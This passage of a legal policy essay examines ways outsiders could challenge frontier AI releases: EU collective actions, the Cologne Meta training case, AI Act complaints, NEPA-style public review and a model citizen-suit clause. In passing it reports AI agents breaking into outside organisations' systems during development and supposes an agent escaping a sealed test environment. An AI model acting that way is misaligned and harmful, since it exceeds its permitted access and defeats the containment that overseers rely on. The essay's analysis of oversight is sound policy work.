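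The choice of legal claim affects this defence. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, objects to nuisance suits that punish companies for how they advertise and discuss lawful products. It contrasts these suits with traditional nuisance cases, which involved land or near-criminal conduct under the defendant's control. A suit over what a developer's AI agents do to other people's computers is closer to the traditional cases than a suit over what its executives have said about AI.

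The most useful precedent for a San Francisco judge may be *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). A man had posted a program that unlocked encrypted films, and a trial judge ordered him to take it down. The California Supreme Court accepted that computer code is speech, but held that an order to protect a trade secret was not a prior restraint, because its purpose had nothing to do with the ideas the code expressed. An outsider could make the same argument about an order that targets a model's ability to break into computers. An appeal court later cancelled the *Bunner* order because so many other people had copied the program before the man posted it that there was probably no secret left to protect.

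## Collective actions and complaints in Europe

A challenger who cannot show an injury in an American court may be able to work with a European organisation that does not have to show one. European Union law lets certain organisations sue companies on behalf of consumers in general. In 2025 a German consumer association used such a right to challenge Meta's AI training, and the court ruled four days before the training began.

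### Organisations that can sue without an injury

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, known as the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to let designated organisations, typically consumer associations, sue companies that break EU consumer law. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be an independent nonprofit that has worked publicly to protect consumers for at least 12 months. An American nonprofit with 60 days to act would therefore need an existing partner, such as noyb, a privacy group that Austria and Ireland have designated.

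The directive covers infringements that "harm or may harm" consumers' collective interests, so an association can act before harm occurs. The association does not have to prove that any consumer lost something or that the company was careless, whereas an American association would have to name an injured member. The European Union also requires member states to make provisional bans available.

A collective action still requires that the company has broken, or is about to break, a law on the directive's list. In 2024, EU legislators added the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to that list.

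German associations can seek an injunction if they have registered and have at least 75 individual members or three member associations. Their cases start in a higher regional court, which saves time. But under German law, anyone who enforces a provisional order that was unjustified from the start must compensate the defendant, even if they acted in good faith. Unlike an American bond, this liability has no upper limit, so an association that wrongly delayed a frontier model could owe far more than its total assets.

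Dutch law is better for an AI safety group because it does not limit collective actions to consumer protection. A foundation or association can sue to protect other people's interests if its articles cover those interests. Since 2020 it has also had to meet stricter rules on governance and representativeness, and the dispute must have a close enough connection with the Netherlands. Judges can relax some of these rules for idealistic groups that do not seek damages. The group must try to negotiate before suing, but two weeks is normally enough.

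The Dutch Civil Code also treats a breach of unwritten standards of proper conduct as unlawful, so a challenger may be able to rely on such a standard even where no statute applies. In 2021 a court in The Hague used one to order Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court cancelled the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single company must cut them. A group suing an AI developer could face the same problem, because a judge might agree that developers owe the public some care but have no accepted standard for how much testing is enough.

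### The Cologne case against Meta

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that on 27 May it would start training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May. The case concerned training, not the release of a model. The Cologne Higher Regional Court heard it on 22 May and ruled the next day, 11 days after the application, whereas Hunt waited more than four months for a ruling in Hawaii.

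The Cologne judges quickly accepted that the association could sue over a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, even before the breach occurred. They did not ask whether Meta had injured anyone. The association lost because, on a summary review, the judges found no breach.

The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. The court accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data to adapt its AI to the region. The posts were already public, and users could keep them out of the training by objecting or making them private. The judges conceded that people who appeared in someone else's posts had no such control, but thought the intrusion was fairly small. They also gave weight to the EU's stated ambition to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

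Two other parts of the ruling matter more for advance challenges. The court did not let the association rely on harm that the finished AI might cause later, such as disinformation or manipulation, because it thought this harm was not yet foreseeable enough and people could take legal action over it separately. American judges have raised similar objections to speculative harm, usually when considering standing. The court also held that it did not matter whether Meta had skipped the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data, because skipping it can lead to a fine but does not by itself make the use of the data unlawful.

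*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) gives a critical account of the hearing, based on the recollections of two people who attended, one of them on the association's side. They recalled that the judges suggested a delay of two or three months, which Meta refused. The judges also indicated that the plan would violate the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, because it combined data from Facebook and Instagram. The next day, the judges ruled that it would not, because Meta was not linking data about the same person across the two services.

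Pesch, a law professor, also objects that the court relied on a one-page press release that Ireland's data protection authority had issued the night before the hearing. The release allowed Meta to proceed if it took certain measures, but cited no provision of the GDPR. The criticism is fair, although judges who must decide within days will naturally look to the regulator. The court in turn influenced Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who had announced at the hearing that he would start his own urgent proceedings against Meta but dropped the plan after the ruling.

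A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again in another German court on 27 June, a month after Meta had started the training. The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed its application on 12 August because SOMI had known about the plan since April and waited too long. Pesch finds this reasoning unconvincing because SOMI was challenging training that was under way and Meta had kept changing its description of the plan. An association that wants an urgent order should still file within weeks of the announcement.

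The Cologne ruling is final in the urgent proceedings, but the association can still bring a full case, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. A later victory would achieve less because, as the court acknowledged, data is hard to remove from a trained model.

German judges do act against generative AI companies that have broken a clear rule. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine German songs without a licence. The plaintiff, GEMA, manages songwriters' copyrights, so it had property rights to enforce, and the copying had already happened.

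### What an AI Act claim could rest on

The AI Act gives associations more duties to enforce, but some do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the application dates as amended this year.

| In force from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the right to complain, and the European Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
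| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that create sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The December 2026 ban is the best fit for a challenge before release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, prohibits a company from putting a system on the market that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A judge can check this by having an expert try to make the images. However, the victims may never have used the product, so the company could argue that the ban does not protect them as consumers.

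For frontier models, the most relevant duty is to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as help with making weapons or a loss of control over the model. This goes further than California's SB 53 because a developer must reduce a serious risk as well as describe it accurately. But the Act does not fix the level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers are expected to set that level themselves. An association could probably win against a developer that had done no assessment, but would find it much harder to prove that a detailed assessment was too optimistic.

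A developer would also argue that associations cannot enforce these duties, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models. A Cologne court rejected a similar argument from Meta about the Digital Markets Act. That ruling does not settle the question for the AI Act, because the Digital Markets Act has an express provision on representative actions, while the AI Act was only added to the directive's list.

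### Complaining to a regulator

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. The complainant does not have to be a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not require it to investigate or to give the complainant a decision.

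Complaints about general-purpose models face another obstacle, because only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on those models. Companies that build products on a model can complain directly to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a concrete risk at EU level. A nonprofit has neither right, so it would need good evidence to persuade one of these companies or the panel to act.

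The 2026 amendments help a little. With some exceptions, the AI Office now also supervises products that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and it can act on public complaints about them. If a national authority sends a reasoned request, the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. A complainant has no right to such an answer. A nonprofit would therefore benefit from asking a national authority to make the request, although four months is twice as long as the nonprofit has before the release.

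If a national authority ignores a complaint, national law determines whether the complainant can sue the authority. The GDPR, by contrast, lets people who complain about the use of their own data sue a privacy regulator that fails to deal with the complaint or to update them within three months.

It is harder to sue the Commission for inaction, because such cases go to the EU courts in Luxembourg, which have a strict standing rule. Since *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), people who challenge a measure addressed to someone else have normally had to show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everybody else. In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji challenged the EU's climate targets as too weak. They lost because climate change affects everyone, even if differently. Europe's generous rules on associations therefore apply in national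 courts, but not in the EU courts, where an outsider would have to challenge the Commission, the main regulator of frontier models. The European Ombudsman can investigate how the Commission handles a complaint, but cannot give it binding orders.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office began using its new powers within weeks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers in late August. It can also test models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

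In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office acted after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

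The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this theory, since its duty to assess systemic risks covers risks that stem from a model's "development". But if that duty always applied during development, the exemption would give the largest developers little protection. If the companies' reading prevails, an association could use the Act to challenge a release but not training or internal tests, where these break-ins began.

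### The Dutch welfare fraud system

Outsiders have had more success against a government's own software. A 2014 law let Dutch authorities combine data on people's work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts in a system called SyRI, which flagged those who seemed likely to commit fraud. Several civil rights groups sued in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

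The groups did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it flagged nor the judges could check whether it was biased. That secrecy was one reason the court found the law's safeguards inadequate.

SyRI was already in use when the groups sued, so the challenge was only partly preventive, though the ruling prevented further use. A similar case would also be hard to bring against a private developer, because the Convention binds states. A group could rely on the ruling to challenge a ministry that planned to adopt an opaque AI system, and would probably do best to sue before the system went live.

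### Environmental rights and climate cases

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU and most European countries have joined, lets people request environmental information from public authorities, take part in decisions on projects such as power stations, and go to court if officials violate these rights or environmental law. Environmental groups that meet national requirements count as having a sufficient interest to challenge decisions on such projects.

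Because of the treaty, some national courts have had to accept challenges they would previously have rejected. German law used to let environmental groups challenge a permit only if it violated somebody's individual rights. In a 2011 case about a coal power station in Lünen, the EU's Court of Justice held that a group could also rely on EU environmental law that protects nature in general.

None of this applies to the release of an AI model, which is not an environmental decision and needs no permit. A data centre might qualify, but, as under NEPA, the review would not cover what the models inside it can do. The treaty's members could extend it to AI. They agreed a similar amendment for genetically modified organisms in 2005, on public participation before officials allow their release.

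The European Court of Human Rights drew on the Aarhus Convention in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). More than 2,000 older Swiss women had formed an association to argue that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to dangerous heatwaves. Four members also sued individually, but the court rejected their claims because they had not shown intense enough exposure or a pressing need for individual protection. It let the association sue, and found by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

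An association can bring such a case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people's rights against climate change, and is qualified to represent those affected. Unlike in an American federal court, it does not have to show that any of its members could sue alone.

An AI safety group could reasonably argue for the same treatment, because the dangers of AI and climate change both spread across whole populations and may fall hardest on people who are too young to vote. But the court tied its new rule to the special features of climate change and still forbids suits on behalf of the public at large. The court could also rely on decades of scientific assessments and on emissions targets that Switzerland had missed, whereas no state has set itself a comparable target for the risk from AI. The women won more than seven years after they first petitioned their government in 2016.

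## Environmental impact review as a model for public deliberation on AI

Neither American nor European law gives the public a chance to comment on a frontier model before its release and receive an answer. NEPA, the US environmental review statute in force since 1970, has led to such a procedure for dams, mines and highways. NEPA seldom applies to AI, but a legislature could adopt a similar procedure for models.

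### From scoping to the final decision

In 1978 a company asked the US Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The resulting dispute, which the Supreme Court decided in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), shows how a full review works.

An environmental impact statement begins with scoping, when the agency announces the review and decides which effects and alternatives to study. Under the U.S. Code, the announcement must include a request for public comment on both. Outsiders have good reason to comment this early because a missing topic is hard to add once the agency has done its research.

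The agency then compares the proposal with alternatives, including taking no action. The Forest Service compared five options, from no resort to a 16-lift ski area for 10,500 skiers. The "no action" option provides a baseline. Without new limits on smoke and traffic, air quality in the valley would fall below state standards even if nobody built the resort, so the resort would be responsible only for the additional pollution. A review of an AI model would need a similar baseline, because some of the danger will exist anyway if rivals' models have the same abilities.

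The agency next circulates a draft impact statement, as the Forest Service did in 1982. Federal rules long gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft, and commenters did not have to show a personal injury. The agency had to respond in the final statement, either by changing its analysis or by explaining why it had not. It then had to wait at least another 30 days before publishing its decision, with the alternatives it had considered and its reasons.

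Most of these steps came from common rules whose repeal the White House confirmed in the Federal Register in January 2026. The request for comments during scoping is still in the statute, but drafts and replies now depend largely on each agency's own procedures. The National Law Review reports a challenge to a mine that officials approved in June 2025, allegedly without a draft or any public comment after scoping. Legislators who wanted this process for AI would therefore be wise to put the draft, the comment period and the duty to reply in the statute.

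### An informed decision, not a good one

The Forest Service studied the resort's effects on 75 species and expected 31 of them to decline and the area to lose a pair of spotted owls, but it still decided to issue the permit. It had only outlined ways to limit the damage, and many of them depended on the county government. An appeals court ruled that the service needed a complete plan for reducing the harm, and a worst-case analysis if it could not get enough information for a proper assessment.

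The Supreme Court has unanimously held that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to discuss environmental harm and possible ways to reduce it in reasonable detail, but does not oblige it to adopt any of them or to choose the least harmful option. Under an AI law modeled on NEPA, a developer could publish an honest account of a grave danger, answer every comment and still release the model. Such a law would rely on companies hesitating to put their names to a document that describes a serious risk next to a safer option they rejected. That pressure is real, but it is probably weakest when a company is competing closely with rivals.

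The government had dropped an earlier rule on worst-case analysis because it said the rule put too much emphasis on highly speculative harms, and the Court also accepted this reason. An AI developer could similarly argue that human extinction is too speculative to emphasize, so legislators would have to decide whether a review must cover unlikely catastrophes.

### How long reviews take and how many end up in court

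The latest official figures, in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), show that the median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Of that year's statements, 41% took two years or less. These times include pauses, some of which the applicants caused. Since 2023 the statute has set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend.

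About 99% of reviews take a shorter form than a full environmental impact statement. They are either environmental assessments or categorical exclusions, which exempt types of action that normally have no significant effect. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the Clean Air Task Force, found that exclusions made up 91% of roughly 32,000 energy reviews.

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation, but that figure includes all the minor actions that nobody would bother to challenge. Among renewable energy projects that had completed full environmental impact statements, Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* found lawsuits against 12 of 32 solar projects and 8 of 16 wind projects. A frontier model important enough to need a full review would probably attract lawsuits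 at a rate closer to these.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 and found that nonprofits brought 72% of them. Ten organisations brought 35%. Agencies won about 80% of the challenges to full statements and to the shorter assessments.

Agencies have won even more often since *Seven County*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to defer to them. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, counted 22 outright wins for agencies, three losses and six mixed results in that year's federal appeals. They put the agencies' success rate at 92% for appeals decided after *Seven County*. A conference presentation from IAIA (2026), an association of impact assessment professionals, reported that agencies had won every appeal so far that year.

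These figures do not show that most of the lawsuits were frivolous. Eric Biber, a law professor, points out in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that success rates alone reveal little about the merits of the cases. Studies of lawsuits also miss the projects that agencies improved because they feared being sued.

### Better projects or more paper?

The best evidence that review changes projects comes from *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of them and credited public comments in 69. They also revised their plans for reducing harm in 45 and chose a new preferred option in 21. Comments therefore seem to matter even though the law doesn't oblige an agency to follow them. But the study relies on the agencies'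 own explanations, and an agency might credit the public with a change it already wanted to make.

Critics have evidence that lawsuits over environmental review delay projects. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 cases and reports that the median project spent 19 months in court. Its main example is a plan to reduce wildfire risk on about 7,000 acres of forest in California. An environmental group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge found the review inadequate and stopped the work, and in 2018 he lifted the order after the Forest Service had supplied more information. A fire burned the whole area in 2020. The lawsuit delayed the work by years, but the order had ended more than two years before the fire, so it can't be the only reason the forest was still untreated.

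Fear of lawsuits also leads agencies to write too much. The Council on Environmental Quality complained in 1978 that the environmental impact statement had become "an end in itself", according to the law firm Holland & Hart (2026). In 2023 Congress limited statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, not counting appendices. Zapatka and Landau found that 35% of later energy statements still exceeded 300 pages.

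NEPA has badly hurt a few clean energy projects and had little direct effect on most of the rest. Resources for the Future found that lawsuits had helped to end three renewable projects and significantly delayed six more. But the defendants won most of the cases, and wind and solar projects that faced lawsuits took about as long to develop as those that did not. Four of the solar projects were operating before the appeals courts had ruled. Zapatka and Landau also cite research showing that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement.

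A review of normal length would be much harder on AI developers, because a frontier model would be out of date after a two-year wait, whereas a solar farm would still be worth building.

### From rivers and forests to algorithms

In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group, adapted environmental review to software that government agencies use to make decisions about people. An agency would assess a system and publish the results before acquiring it, invite public comments and let outside researchers study its effects. People could also challenge an inadequate assessment. Such an assessment is easier for a program that scores welfare applications than for a frontier model, because the agency knows what the program is for and whom it will affect.

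In 2021, the law professor Andrew Selbst identified two aims for requiring private firms to carry out algorithmic impact assessments: to make firms think about social harm early enough to prevent it, and to create records from which policymakers can learn. He expected firms to undermine the first aim because they would have a lot of discretion and would want to protect their profits and avoid liability. The second aim can succeed even if compliance is patchy. If he is right, early reviews of AI models might stop very few releases, but regulators would still learn from them how developers test their models and which of the developers' predictions turn out wrong.

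Metcalf and colleagues add that a developer must do most of the documenting itself, so it can choose which effects to record. Public comments during scoping would partly correct this, because outsiders could ask for the review to cover topics the developer would prefer to leave out.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a long questionnaire about an automated system's impact before using it to make or support decisions about people. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as expert review and a final decision by a human. The department publishes the results and must tell people how to contest a decision. But it does not have to publish a draft for comment or reply to critics before it starts using the system.

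*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between making a government's AI visible and giving people a way to challenge it. It cites a study that found Canada's federal AI register does the first but not the second. Frontier developers' own reports have much the same weakness.

### What system cards contain and what they lack

Developers of frontier models already produce much of the technical content of an impact statement. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A good system card covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and sometimes includes outside testers' findings. Some developers also publish separate risk reports, and statutes such as California's SB 53 now require some of this information.

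System cards rarely compare alternatives. They describe the release the developer chose, with little about what would happen if the developer waited, withheld the tools that let the model act on other computers, or started with a small group of partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Without that comparison, a reader can learn that a risk is "acceptable" but not how much an easy precaution would have reduced it.

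The public also has no part in writing them. Outside testers work at the developer's invitation. Any other critic who finds a mistake in a test can publish the finding, but the developer has no duty to reply.

### A review in 42 days

In the earlier example, a nonprofit learns of a release 60 days ahead. Suppose a new statute requires a short public review before the release. The developer writes the draft, and a federal agency checks it and takes responsibility for its contents, as NEPA already allows for private projects.

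| Day | What the developer and the agency do | What the nonprofit can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publish a draft with test results and alternatives, including no release | Ask specialists to examine the tests |
| 21 | Close the comment period | Have its objections and evidence in by this date |
| 35 | Publish replies and any changes to the draft | Check whether the replies deal with its objections |
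| 42 | Publish the final decision and the reasons for it | Take any remaining objection to the press, an enforcer or, if the statute allows, a court |
| 60 | Release the model, if that was the decision | Compare the release with what the developer promised |

Suppose the draft reports that the model's agents never escaped from a sealed test environment, but each test lasted only two hours and customers will be able to run the agents for days. The nonprofit points this out on day 15. The developer can run a 72-hour test, limit sessions to two hours at launch, or explain why longer sessions are no more dangerous. The nonprofit only has to find a gap that the developer cannot easily explain, whereas most courts would require it to prove that an escape is likely.

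A 42-day review would take about one-nineteenth as long as the median environmental statement, and the schedule has no time for scoping. The agency could do the scoping once a year for all of a developer's models, and each release review could build on the result. Under NEPA, an agency can similarly study a whole programme and then write shorter statements for individual projects. For low-carbon energy, Zapatka and Landau found that these follow-up statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The sample was small, and the 593 days exclude the programme study.

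Haste may also make lawsuits more likely. In 2010 and 2011, federal officials hurried wind and solar projects on public land through review so they could qualify for stimulus funding. Opponents challenged ten of the solar and three of the wind projects, and complained that the rush had produced inadequate statements. Resources for the Future found no lawsuits filed after January 2014 against the same agency's reviews of renewable projects. Ruple and Race found fewer challenges where agencies had spent more time on their statements. The early projects may have drawn more opposition for other reasons, such as their locations, but 21 days is short for specialists who first have to get access to a model. The statute could help by giving qualified outsiders that access on day 0.

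The 18 days between the decision and the release would also leave little time to sue. In the renewable energy cases, plaintiffs filed only 10 of 27 federal lawsuits within 60 days of the decision they challenged.

Replying to the public in 14 days is more manageable when the developer can answer duplicate comments together. The White House received about 108,385 comments on its repeal of the NEPA rules, but around 90,000 were form letters and only about 457 were unique. A developer that received 457 unique comments would have to answer about 33 a day. A nonprofit with 1,000,000 members would gain little by having them all send the same letter. But AI can now write thousands of differently worded letters that make the same point, so the duty should be to answer each distinct objection, not each comment.

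Written comments are a poor way to decide how much risk a society should accept, because they favour experts and organised groups. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes using public hearings and citizens' assemblies to write the principles that developers would use to train their models. An assembly could not meet for every release, but it could decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and reviewers could apply that decision to each release.

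### Secrets, updates and effects nobody foresees

Some test results will be classified or commercially sensitive, and others would be dangerous to publish. A draft can report, without describing the step, that a model helped beginners with a step towards making a pathogen. Reviewers with security clearance could read the full results and publish their own conclusions. The public would have to trust those reviewers, since it could not criticise methods it had not seen. The agency should decide what stays secret, because a developer would be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous.

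A review tied to public release would come too late for models already in use inside the company, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack. To cover these models, the 42 days would have to begin before the developer gave a new model broad access to its own systems or the internet. Developers would object, with some justification, that an early draft would reveal their plans to competitors. A confidential review at that stage, followed by a public one before release, might be a reasonable compromise, although outsiders would have no say in the first.

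Frequent updates would also complicate review, because a developer that changed its model every month would still be answering comments on one version when the next was ready. The statute could exempt minor updates, much as NEPA's categorical exclusions exempt minor actions, and require a new review when an update adds a dangerous ability or weakens a safeguard. NEPA lets agencies rely on a programme study for five years unless important new information appears, but even one year might be too long for AI.

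Exemptions would give developers a reason to split a large change into several small ones. Environmental groups often accuse agencies of dividing projects this way. Danko and colleagues found four such claims in the 2025 appeals, all of which failed. An AI statute could make splitting less useful by comparing each update with the last reviewed version rather than the previous update.

Effects that nobody can identify in advance are the hardest to deal with. The Forest Service could not predict exactly where people would build around the ski resort, but it knew that more houses would mean more wood smoke. A frontier model may have abilities that its developer never thought to test, and users may combine it with tools that do not exist yet. The developer could list the warning signs that would make it restrict or withdraw the model, and open a new review if one appeared. A longer comment period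 would not solve the problem, but if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it will lose control of access, and only the review before release can prevent harm. That is a good reason to allow more than 42 days in such cases.

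## Drafting a public right to sue, and the case against one

The developer itself makes the decision at the end of the 42-day review. If it ignored every objection, its critics could go to the press, but they could not force it to respond unless the legislature had also given somebody a right to sue. Legislators drafting such a right would have to decide what outsiders may enforce, which outsiders may enforce it, and what a judge may order.

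### Which duty, and who may enforce it

A duty to publish an assessment is the easiest to enforce. A judge can compare the document with a list of required contents, and the developer can fix an omission within days. But, like NEPA, this duty would allow a developer to release a system whose dangers it had described honestly.

Requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks would go further. If a developer promised to test its agents for 72 hours and stopped after two, an outsider could sue to enforce the promise. But precise promises are the easiest to sue over, so company lawyers would probably make the frameworks vaguer after the first lost case. The legislature could limit this by listing matters on which a framework must contain a number or a firm commitment.

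Only a safety standard would make a dangerous release unlawful in itself. A broad standard, such as the ban on "unreasonable risk" that New York dropped from the RAISE Act, would leave the judge to decide how much risk is reasonable. Narrow standards are more practical because an engineer can check whether a developer met them, for example whether agents under test had a route to the internet. A legislature could start with publication requirements and a few narrow standards, then add more as measurement improves.

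If anyone may sue, someone can challenge a danger that affects everybody, but so can anyone with a grudge against an AI company. Limiting the right to people with a concrete interest satisfies federal courts and keeps out those with no stake, but it also excludes many of the people who worry most about catastrophe. One compromise is to accredit organisations, as the European Union does with consumer groups. A state could register organisations that have worked on AI safety for at least a year, publish their accounts and take no money from developers. The criteria should be simple enough for a clerk to apply, because officials might otherwise refuse to register a group they dislike.

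A state legislature would naturally send these suits to its own courts, where Article III does not apply. Congress could also let plaintiffs bring claims under a federal AI statute in state courts. Justice Thomas noted in his *TransUnion* dissent that state courts might become the only place to bring some federal claims, because the majority had closed the federal courts to uninjured plaintiffs. But judges in different states could reach different conclusions about the same model.

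### Timing, evidence and remedies

The comment period can replace the notice that citizen suits normally require, if petitioners may raise in court only the objections they made in their comments. The Supreme Court applied a similar rule in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), a NEPA case about Mexican trucks, when it refused to consider alternatives that the challengers had not raised in their comments. An AI statute would need an exception for facts that emerge later, such as a leaked test result.

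The standard of review determines how much the judge has to learn. A fresh hearing on the danger, like the one in the fluoride case, gives outsiders the best chance of correcting a wrong assessment but can take years. A judge with 15 days can realistically decide only whether the developer answered the objection and had evidence for its answer, which favours the developer in a close case.

An order to publish puts little burden on the developer, and an order to reconsider puts more, although the developer may reach the same decision again. Either order could come too late, so the judge also needs the power to delay the release for a limited time.

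Legislators must also decide what happens if the judge misses the deadline. When a losing bidder protests a federal contract in time, work on the contract normally stops automatically while the Government Accountability Office takes up to 100 days to decide. An automatic pause protects the protester but also lets anyone with a weak protest delay the work. After a missed deadline, an AI release could go ahead if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, but an irreversible release of the weights should wait.

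Some evidence would be dangerous to discuss in public. Judges already protect trade secrets by letting only lawyers and experts see them. The secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance offers a useful model for more sensitive material. In 2015, Congress told that court to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances in important cases. A similar lawyer could question a developer's secret test results on the petitioner's behalf.

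### An illustrative clause

A short clause could combine these choices as follows.

1. A developer may release a covered model only after it has published the results of every test in the schedule, the safeguards it will use, and a reasoned answer to each distinct objection that the public submitted on time.
2. Within three days of the developer's final decision, a person may petition the court if the developer has breached paragraph 1, the person raised the point in a comment or could not have known of it in time, and the breach threatens that person's health, property, services or computer systems. In a state court, an accredited organisation need not show such a threat.
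3. Loss of business to the developer is not a threat under paragraph 2.
4. The court must rule within 15 days. It may order the developer to publish or reconsider, and may delay the release until the developer complies, for at most 30 days. If the court misses its deadline, the release may go ahead unless it would make the model's weights public.
5. The court must hear in private any evidence that would help someone cause serious harm, and may appoint an expert and a lawyer with security clearance to examine it.
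6. A successful petitioner recovers reasonable legal and expert costs and no other payment. Anyone who files a frivolous petition pays the developer's costs.

The hospital that uses a model to screen for sepsis could petition in either kind of court. If it had asked for the new version's error rates during the comment period and the developer had left them out, it could show both a breach and a threat to its patients. The judge could delay the release until the developer published the error rates.

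An advocacy group with no affected member could use the clause only in state court, and only if it were accredited. A federal judge would have to dismiss its petition under *Summers*, whatever Congress wrote. The group could still pay for the hospital's experts or look for a member whose systems the release threatens.

A rival developer could easily meet Article III's standing requirement, because losing customers is an ordinary economic injury. The constitutional test would therefore admit the plaintiff with the worst motive and exclude the nonprofit. Paragraph 3 would keep out a rival whose only injury is lost customers. It would still let a rival sue if the developer's agents threatened the rival's own servers, as it should, because the rival would then be in the same position as Hugging Face. A rival could also secretly fund a friendly nonprofit, so petitioners should have to disclose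 who is paying for the case.

### From day 42 to day 60

In the earlier example, the developer had tested its agents for only two hours at a time, and on day 15 a nonprofit pointed out that customers would run them for days. Suppose the developer replies on day 35 that it "takes long sessions seriously" and confirms the release on day 42. The nonprofit, which is accredited, petitions a state court by day 45.

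The developer hands over its test records by day 48. The judge hears the sensitive details in private on day 52, holds a public hearing on day 55 and rules by day 60. The judge has to decide only whether the reply addresses the objection, and it plainly doesn't. If the developer then runs a 72-hour test and publishes the result, it might lose about a week.

If an agent escapes during the new test, the developer must publish that result too, but the clause would still allow it to release the model. Stopping the release would require a safety standard or an enforcer with emergency powers, though the nonprofit would at least have given that enforcer proof of an escape.

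### How much a law can make a developer publish

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, so a duty to publish an assessment could be unconstitutional. In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI is challenging California's AB 2013 on this ground. The statute requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information.

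The outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), applies to purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service.

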